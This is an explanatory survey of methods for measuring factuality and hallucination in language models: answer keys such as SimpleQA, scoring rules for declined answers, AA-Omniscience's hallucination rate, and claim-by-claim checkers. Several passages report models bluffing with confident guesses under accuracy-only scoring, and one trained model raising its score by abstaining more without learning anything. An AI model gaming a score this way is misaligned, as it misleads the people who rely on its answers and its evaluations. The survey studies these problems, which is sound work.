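# Measuring factuality and hallucination in language models against verified answers

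## What is being measured and what counts as truth

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Their answers to factual questions usually read well whether or not they are true. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. To measure how often models hallucinate, researchers compare the models' answers with something they accept as true, such as a list of correct answers, a set of web pages or an expert's judgement.

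Developers publish the resulting numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, includes error rates on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, and scores on health questions. The numbers also affect which model people choose. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives as a reason to pay more for Claude Fable 5 that the cheaper Claude Opus 5 hallucinates more. Developers also use such measures in training, so a fault in the measure can end up in the model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examines five training methods that reward a model for doing well on measures of this kind.

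### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with a text that the model received, such as an article it was asked to summarise, whether or not that text is right. Many errors violate both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it.

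A true answer can contradict the text a model was given. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would probably record a hallucination because the answer contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would not, because the answer is true. "Hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and it later came to mean a false statement about the world.

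Liu and colleagues propose that testers state the standard of truth for every test. The tester specifies a reference world W, which contains everything that counts as true for the test, and a policy P for deciding which source to follow when two conflict. Each claim c in the answer to an input x then has a truth value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown, relative to W and P. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The answer about Holmes therefore contains a hallucination if W is the passage about Baker Street, but not if W is the real world.

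*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" both for giving long answers that stick to a supplied document and for answering short questions from memory. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. Of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o3 came second to last on the documents (36.2%) but fourth from memory (57.1%), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on the documents (69.9%) but ninth from memory (30.7%). These differences are partly due to how the tests work, since the document test fails a whole answer for a single ungrounded claim and also fails answers that dodge the request. Still, a claim that one model is "more factual" than another is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two abilities was tested.

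### "False" and "not supported"

When a checker finds no evidence for or against a claim, the claim may be false, it may be true but poorly documented, or the search may have been inadequate. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, warned its annotators not to treat missing evidence as refutation. If their articles report that India has overtaken China in population but give no date, a claim that dates the event has "insufficient evidence".

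How much hangs on the difference is clear from Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected answers from a pool of eleven models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators then checked each claim against up to ten pages from vetted websites. One answer stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, and a page saying that the service is free refuted it. Overall the annotators found 929 claims supported (48.6%), 250 refuted (13.1%) and 559 with too little evidence either way (29.2%). The other 175 were opinions and the like, which nobody could check. From these counts one can work out at least three error rates for the same answers:

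| What counts as an error | Out of which claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | All 1,738 checkable claims | 14% |
| Refuted | The 1,179 claims that the evidence settles | 21% |
| Refuted or too little evidence | All 1,738 checkable claims | 47% |

Only two of the 1,913 claims had no page to inspect, so a lack of search results does not explain the unsettled claims. A wider search might still have settled more of them, because the annotators saw only vetted sites and no PDF files.

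Many scores merge "refuted" and "not enough information", partly because people find the two labels hard to separate. For *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that take several facts to check, an additional annotator relabelled 100 claims and matched the majority label 63% of the time when the two labels were separate, and 90% of the time when they were combined into "not supported". *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset built from the work of professional fact-checkers, notes that many agencies also mark a claim as refuted when nobody can produce evidence for it; its own annotators were instructed to relabel such cases. Automatic checkers often have no separate label for missing evidence, so a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same mark as a false one, as Amatya and colleagues point out.

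Definitions of hallucination differ on whether unverifiable claims count. Liu and colleagues label such claims "unknown" and do not count them. Two surveys, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), count them when the model presents them as fact. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently, and as an error if the model expresses doubt. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ because they rely on different definitions.

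### The four parts of an evaluator

This kind of measurement needs questions, a reference, a grader that compares the answers with the reference, and a scoring rule that turns the grader's labels into a number. Together, these make up the evaluator. An invented example shows what each part does. A model is asked, "When did the Calder Street Library open?" and answers, "It opened in 1931, and Ida Renn designed it."

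A model's score depends partly on which questions the testers choose. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that none of five freely downloadable models had answered correctly. OpenAI warns that its flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use. A 30% error rate on hard questions about obscure libraries would be a poor estimate of how often the model misleads the average user.

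The reference answer here is only "1931" and includes nothing about the architect. Reference answers can also become outdated. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they attached a date to every label.

The answer then goes to a grader, which is now usually another language model. If the reference answer is only "1931", the grader would mark the year as correct and ignore the claim about Ida Renn. A grader that works claim by claim would first split the answer into two claims, that the library opened in 1931 and that Renn designed it. Either kind of grader needs a rule for how close an answer must be, such as whether "the early thirties" is acceptable. In Cheng and colleagues' list, the answer to a question about a chemical's boiling point is 206 °C, and the acceptable range is 203 to 206 °C. Their grader can also return "unknown"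 for uncertain cases, and they average three gradings of each answer.

The same answer can get different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose an answer about a library gives the correct year and names Renn as the architect. If only the year counts, the answer scores 100%. If the grader checks each claim against web pages that confirm the year but don't mention the architect, factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is 50%. Under a rule that fails any answer with an unsupported claim, the score is zero. Renn may well have designed the library, but both of these rules count the claim as unsupported. A rule also has to specify how to score a model's reply that it does not know, which can count as a miss, be penalized less than a wrong answer, or be excluded from the calculation.

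### Three sources of truth

An answer key is a fixed list of questions with one verified answer each. It gives every model the same test, and once the list exists, testing a new model requires only running it and the grader. The drawback is that few kinds of questions fit on such a list. Cheng and colleagues required each question to ask for one fact and to have a single unambiguous, stable answer found in Wikipedia, and three annotators checked every question-answer pair. Most of what people ask a chatbot would not meet these requirements. The annotators also marked a proposed answer "inaccurate" if they could find nothing online to support it. This again merges false answers with unsupported ones, but it does less harm here because a doubtful pair can be corrected or dropped before any model is tested.

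Retrieving evidence at scoring time allows evaluators to ask questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. The evaluator breaks an answer of any length into claims, searches for each one, and has the grader compare the claim with the pages found. This makes the reference unstable, because it depends on the wording of the query, the search engine and what people have put online. If the only record of the Calder Street architect is a ledger in the town archive, the claim about Renn fails even if it is true. Amatya and colleagues call such scores "mere proxies for factuality", and say the same of scores from answer keys, which depend on a grader's opinion that two answers match.

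A local historian who had read the ledger would pass both claims. That is the attraction of a human verdict: an expert can settle what no web page does, and can notice when a true statement misleads. It is also expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, and their answers contained 11.3 claims on average, which comes to roughly $85 for one answer. (Their annotators worked from retrieved pages, so the sources of truth can be mixed.)

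With a rubric, a person lists once what a good answer to a question must contain, and a grader can apply that list to any number of models. In the image part of their test, Cheng and colleagues showed models a photograph of a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and when it was introduced. The rubric listed two essential facts, the engine's identity and the year 1949. A response that named the engine but gave other years covered the first fact and contradicted the second. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a longer answer has more chances to include the listed points. OpenAI corrects for length on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based test of answers for clinicians, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

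### How well two judges agree, and how good an alarm is

Human judges disagree with each other, and graders disagree with humans, so studies need a way to say by how much. The plain percentage of agreement flatters everyone when one label is common. Take 100 claims, and two judges who each mark 90 of them as supported. They give the same label to 90 of the 100. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "supported" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both "unsupported" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, an agreement of 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

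kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low kappa here is fair because the judges often disagreed about which claims to reject. The counts imply that they rejected the same 5 claims and disagreed on 10 others, so they agreed on a third of the 15 claims that at least one of them rejected.

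A lower percentage of agreement can even go with a higher kappa. Two of the Amatya study's authors independently judged a sample of 300 claims and agreed on only 78% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.50. They had balanced the sample between claims that an automatic checker had accepted and claims it had rejected, which made agreement by chance less likely. The 78% agreement and the kappa of 0.50 together imply a chance agreement of about 56%.

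Some checkers score how suspicious each claim looks instead of giving a verdict. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well these scores separate false claims from true ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Say two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

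Acting on a score requires choosing a threshold and flagging every claim that scores above it. The precision of the flag is the share of flagged claims that really are errors, and its recall is the share of all errors that it identifies. This precision describes a checker, unlike factual precision, which describes an answer. In Cheng and colleagues' image test, the flag for contradictions had a precision of 63.4% and a recall of 78.3% against human annotators, so more than a third of the flags were wrong and over a fifth of the contradictions were missed.

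Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. A detector might flag 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 450 false claims and 50 true ones, a precision of 90%. If only 50 are false, it flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, and precision drops to 32%. Recall is 90% in both cases, and AUROC is also the same if the score distributions for true claims and for false claims don't change.

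Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore in their audit, an automatic checker that extracts claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results, and its rejections were unreliable. Where the two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. About a third of those rejected claims did have support in the evidence, so the factual precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, too low.

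## Short questions with a verified answer key

A fixed answer key needs no web search at scoring time, so most of the work and most of the chances for error come before any model is tested.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 questions that soon became a standard test of what models can recall. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write short questions, each with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept a question only if the two agreed. Most questions also had to get a false answer from GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which kept the test hard. GPT-4o scored under 40%.

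A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and disagreed with the key on 5.6%. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand and attributed half of them to mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradict each other. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 3% of the key is wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because this check misses errors that all three people took from the same mistaken web page.

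### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found SimpleQA repetitive. It had 119 questions asking for the founding date of a Colombian municipality, so a model that had memorised a table of those dates would get credit 119 times. Seven questions asked in which episode of *South Park* something happened, and nearly a third of all questions asked for a date. Some of the source links were also dead or irrelevant.

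The team, from Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages and scored Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage. (The score is the harmonic mean explained further down; 100 is perfect.)

| The question set at each stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Without near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
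| Without sources that restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| With a balance of topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Without questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| With acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Without the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

To find near-duplicates, Haas and colleagues converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looked for pairs that were too close together. They then compared the questions' wording and reviewed those matches by hand. The crawler stage removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages had limited how AI companies may use them.

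Where sources conflicted, the team compared the key with the original source pages and with answers from several models that could search the web. They corrected the key where they could and dropped questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer. They also dropped numerical questions if the sources differed from the key by more than 5%. These checks removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%.

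The next stage changed how numeric answers were graded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost two points on the same questions. OpenAI's grader had required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. For example, it marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the key had 8,282. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numeric answer in the key. Counts up to 50 usually have to match exactly, mid-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%.

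### Three grades, and the answers that fall between them

OpenAI's grader labels each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because the grader marks down any contradiction of the key, even a hedged one. Responses that say "I don't know" or suggest looking the answer up are labeled "not attempted".

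Real responses are often longer and vaguer than these. To find the ones that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the old grader mark each response ten times, with its randomness turned up, then read the responses whose marks disagreed most. The disagreements came from responses with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and soft refusals. One response about the television series *Severance* said at length that a character had worked in his department for a very long time, but didn't give the number of years.

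The revised instructions tell the grader to judge only the part of a response that answers the question. A response may mention several candidates but must settle on one, because otherwise a model could get credit by listing every plausible answer. For a question about Barack Obama's children, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, while a list of three possible pairs of names counts as not attempted. A vague answer such as "around 100k" also counts as not attempted.

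### Choosing questions because models failed them

Like SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard, is meant to be hard. It has 2,104 questions, half of them private. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users ask and selected those on less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each using a search engine, and they kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft. Human annotators checked only the questions that all five downloadable models had missed, and they could see the drafted answer while checking. For SimpleQA, OpenAI had a second person answer without seeing the first answer, which is safer because it is easier to approve a plausible wrong answer than to come up with the same one independently.

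The last stage of SimpleQA Verified shows how this kind of selection lowers a score. The team discarded 73 questions that their filter models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then fell from 58.4% of 1,073 questions to 55.6% of the remaining 1,000. The removal alone can explain this drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 627 correct answers before it, and if those included all 73 discarded questions, 554 would remain, for a score of 55.4%.

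The filter can also bias the ranking. SimpleQA Verified selected questions partly because GPT-4o failed them, then tested GPT-4o on the resulting set. Its score was 3.5 points lower than on the original set. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same developer as one of the filter models, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only statistically significant drops among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points although the filter also included a Gemini model, so sharing a developer with a filter model doesn't fully explain the drops. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering with models that do not appear on their leaderboard. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted their answers and also grades the responses, and the top two models are Gemini 3 Pro (76.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.2%). A mixed panel of graders produced the same ranking, but the drafting stage could still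 favor Gemini models because it kept only questions that Gemini could answer with search.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong and the filter keeps the question. If 300 of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the filter models fail 30% of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones, the filter keeps 2,910 sound questions and 300 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 9%. This may partly explain why Haas and colleagues threw out 12% of their questions over conflicting sources when OpenAI had estimated an error rate of 3%, since they had already favoured hard questions several times by that stage. Cheng and colleagues were right to check the key after filtering.

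### Scoring a model that declines to answer

Once the grader has sorted the responses into correct, wrong and declined, there are several ways to calculate a score. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, Model A might answer every question, getting 400 right and 600 wrong, while Model B gets 350 right and 150 wrong and declines the other 500.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | When one more guess helps model B |
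|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 40% | 35% | Always |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 70% | If it is more than 70% likely to be right |
| Harmonic mean of these two accuracies (F1) | 0.40 | 0.47 | If it is more than 23% likely to be right |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 60% | 15% | Never |
| Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 23% | Never |
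| Right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | −20 | +20 | If it is more than 50% likely to be right |

Model A has the higher plain accuracy but does worse on every other measure. A model can score 100% for accuracy on attempted questions by answering the one question it is sure of and declining the other 999. SimpleQA Verified prevents this by using as its headline score the harmonic mean of that accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, the harmonic mean is 2c / (a + n), so model B scores 700 / 1,500, or about 0.47. Another attempt adds one to the denominator, and a correct answer adds two to the numerator, so attempting a question raises the expected score whenever the chance of success exceeds half the current score. The harmonic mean therefore discourages only guesses that are very likely to be wrong. A model with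 a score of 0.47 would still raise its expected score by answering a question it has a 25% chance of getting right.

The choice of scoring rule changes how models rank. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%). But GPT-5 declines 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, and GPT-5 scores higher on both attempted questions (64.3% against 58.2%) and the harmonic mean. In a more extreme case, Claude Opus 4 declines 64.5% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified and answers only 19.2% correctly, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts (54.1%) is slightly higher than GPT-5's.

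### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version as 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 economically relevant topics in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company now asks models 3,000 private questions, once each and without tools.

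The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines two measures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The net score, also called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy and net score, and Google's Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates. In the table, the figures for Fable come from that page, and those for the other models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The remaining entries, including every share of wrong answers, are calculated from the published numbers, so they can be off by a point or more, and Fable's hallucination rate can be off by several.

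| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

Fable has the best net score and, of these four models, the worst hallucination rate. It answers most questions correctly, and on the few others it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Whether Fable is better than Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three times the credit for a right one, Carbon would score slightly higher than Fable, and if it were five times the credit, Gemini 4 Argon would score higher than both.

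A model's hallucination rate can go up when it learns something, even if it makes no new errors. Suppose model B from the worked example now correctly answers 100 of the questions it used to decline, and makes the same 150 errors. Its rate rises from 23% (150/650) to 27% (150/550). A model can also have a low rate and know little. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. That rate means it declined or only partly answered 92% of the questions it did not get right.

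This property carries over into the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Out of every 1,000 questions, a model with Fable's figures would get about 790 right and 120 wrong, and decline 90. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise by a tenth of a point, but its hallucination rate would go from 120/210 to 120/209, and the weighted total would fall slightly. Turning a wrong answer into a right one would still raise the total.

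### How press reports misread the rate

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, but journalists have read it as the share of all answers that are false. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The same article counts Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of the questions, and Carbon gave a wrong answer to no more than 2.3% of all questions. The misreading matters more when the rate is higher. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% but is wrong on about one question in six.

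The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. When the article came out, Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon second, with a hallucination rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting against Argon's 4%. At the medium setting, Carbon also has a rate of 4% and is now first on the results page. The reasoning setting, which headlines rarely mention, matters more here than the difference between the two models.

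### Does accuracy-only scoring teach models to guess?

OpenAI's September 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to scoring. In Voss's summary, training rewards confident answers and gives no credit for accurately expressing uncertainty, so models learn to bluff. The remedy is to measure both how well models answer and how well they decline to answer.

Under plain accuracy, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Suppose model B guesses on the 500 questions it declined and gets a quarter of them right. It then has 475 right answers and 525 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 35% to 47.5%, past model A's, while its false statements more than triple. A developer who picks the version with the best accuracy will pick the one that guesses. When it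 launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism of every major test then in use, and reported that all but three of the models it had tried were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. The tester can state the penalty in the question so that the model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

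This argument is hard to fault as an account of incentives, but less convincing as an explanation of why models hallucinate. Developers faced the same accuracy rankings but released models that behaved very differently. On SimpleQA Verified, eight of 13 models attempted more than 94% of the questions, as the argument predicts, while Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two smallest GPT-5 models declined more than half. Evidently a developer can accept a lower accuracy score to get fewer false answers. We cannot tell from this comparison how much of the other models' guessing came from the scoring.

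A penalty also helps only if the model has some signal of which answers are likely to be right. When OpenAI asked its models to state their confidence as a percentage, they gave higher figures for answers that were more often right, but the figures were consistently too high. OpenAI also put each question to the models 100 times and counted how often the most common answers came back. Answers that recurred more often were more often correct, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. So at least some models have a usable signal, but no penalty will catch an error that a model repeats every time with full confidence.

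The right size for the penalty also depends on the use. One point per error is too lenient for drug doses and too strict for a pub quiz. Artificial Analysis itself exempts areas such as writing new code, where a failed attempt can still be useful. With a penalty, a model can also raise its score by abstaining more, without learning anything. One of the trained models in Amatya and colleagues' study did better on SimpleQA for this reason. The sensible course is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits them and compute every score in the tables above.

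### Wrong, outdated and leaked answers

Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models. When GPT-4o scored under 40% on SimpleQA, a 3% error rate in the key made little difference. The same rate would matter much more for a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which attempts about half of the AA-Omniscience questions and is marked wrong on only about 2% of the whole test. If the key were wrong for 3% of the questions it attempted, correct answers could be marked wrong on 1.5% of the whole test, which is most of that 2%. Artificial Analysis revised faulty questions for version 1.1, so its key may well have a lower error rate than SimpleQA's, but differences between very low hallucination rates still depend on that error rate.

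Sampling error is also a problem. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. GPT-5's lead over o3 on SimpleQA Verified, 52.3 to 51.9, is therefore too small to show that it recalls facts better.

Keys also go out of date. Both OpenAI and Cheng and colleagues asked for stable answers, and Cheng and colleagues accept a changeable fact only if the question fixes the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" But one of their own examples breaks this rule. It asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record without giving a date, and the key's answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws would be wrong if he fought again. Haas and colleagues found a related fault in SimpleQA, where some questions ask for a month and year but the key gives a full date, or the reverse.

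Contamination means that a model's training data includes the test questions. In a test of memory, the facts themselves are supposed to be in the training data, and Cheng and colleagues insisted on Wikipedia because nearly every developer trains on it. The problem arises when a model has seen a question together with its answer, because it can then repeat the answer without having learned the fact elsewhere. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA in 2024, and Haas and colleagues say that it is hard to tell whether later gains on it reflect better recall or models fitted to its quirks. Their own 1,000 questions come from the same public set, so their repairs don't solve this problem.

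Private questions are the usual defence against contamination. They also help detect it, since a model that has memorised the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared scores on the two sets for 86 models at the launch of version 1.1 and found almost no difference. The average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991. This is not yet much evidence about contamination, because the company had only just released the new public set, after adjusting it to match the private one, and models had had no time to train on it. The comparison will be more useful later, when a model that scores several points higher on the public questions will stand out.

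Models with search tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, according to Haas and colleagues. The scores are therefore useful for judging a model that works from memory, but not a chatbot that looks things up before answering.

### Asking easy questions again and again

Models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once, so the test cannot reveal whether a model that gets a question right may get it wrong on another attempt or when the wording changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests for this kind of failure with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four,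 an original and three close variants, and the models answer them repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the strict measure, with 92.4%.

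For the best models, most of the gap is what one would expect from a small error rate when all four answers must be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't require any special inconsistency in the models, though it still matters to anyone who needs the same task done correctly a thousand times. Here too, the original prompts were selected by failure, since each qualified only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

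Few of these prompts test knowledge of the world, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks, so the results do not measure how often models misstate facts. However, the method would transfer easily to factual questions. Asking the questions from an existing answer key several times, with different wording, would separate the facts a model reliably gets right from those it gets right only sometimes.

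### What a key cannot show about long answers

OpenAI left open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. Accuracy on short answers may not closely predict accuracy on long ones, because the tester decides which fact a short answer must contain, while the model chooses what to include in a biography or an explanation. It can keep to claims that are likely to be correct, or add details that nobody asked for. An answer key cannot list every statement that such an answer might contain.

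A grader also ignores anything a response adds to the fact in the key, as with the architect of the Calder Street Library. One item in SimpleQA Verified asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. A model correctly answered Sri Prakasa, and added that he served until 27 May 1950. Either the question or the response has the year wrong, but the response still counts as correct under the revised instructions.

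## Long answers checked claim by claim against retrieved evidence

Evaluators that check a long answer claim by claim work in several steps. An error at any step can change the score, and much of the work since 2023 has gone into fixing individual steps.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks a model about the Calder Street Library, the invented library from earlier, and it answers: "The library opened in 1931. Ida Renn designed it, and she later taught in Leeds. It is a delightful place to spend an afternoon." The evaluator first extracts the four claims, then rewrites each one to stand alone, because "she" doesn't identify anyone in a search query. "She later taught in Leeds" becomes "Ida Renn, the architect of the Calder Street Library, later taught in Leeds." This rewriting can cause an error. If Renn taught in Leeds but someone else designed the library, a grader may reject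 the true claim because the rewrite added a false one to it.

Next, the evaluator drops statements that nobody can check, such as that an afternoon was delightful. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model sort the pieces of an answer into facts, claims, instructions, disclaimers, questions and other types, and checks only the facts and claims. It is not always clear whether a piece can be checked. To check that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small", a grader needs both bandwidths and a view on what counts as small. A checker must also be exact about units. The paper's example of a plainly checkable fact gives the RTX 3060 card a bandwidth of 360 gigabits per second, but the true figure is 360 gigabytes per second, eight times as much.

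For each remaining claim, the evaluator writes a search query and collects the results, usually the short excerpts that a search engine shows under each link. A grader reads the results and labels the claim as supported or not, and a formula turns the labels into a score.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues popularized this method with *FActScore* (2023). They had models write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Because one sentence often mixes true and false statements, they split the sentences into "atomic facts" and paid annotators to check each against Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose average score for a model came within two percentage points of the annotators' average.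 The averages can match even when the automatic version misjudges individual claims, because wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones.

In 2024 Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their evaluator, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE writes a query for a claim, reads the excerpts, uses them to write another query, and gives its verdict after five rounds. Wei and colleagues also added the step that makes claims stand alone and a filter for claims irrelevant to the question. For their test, LongFact, they had a language model write 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.

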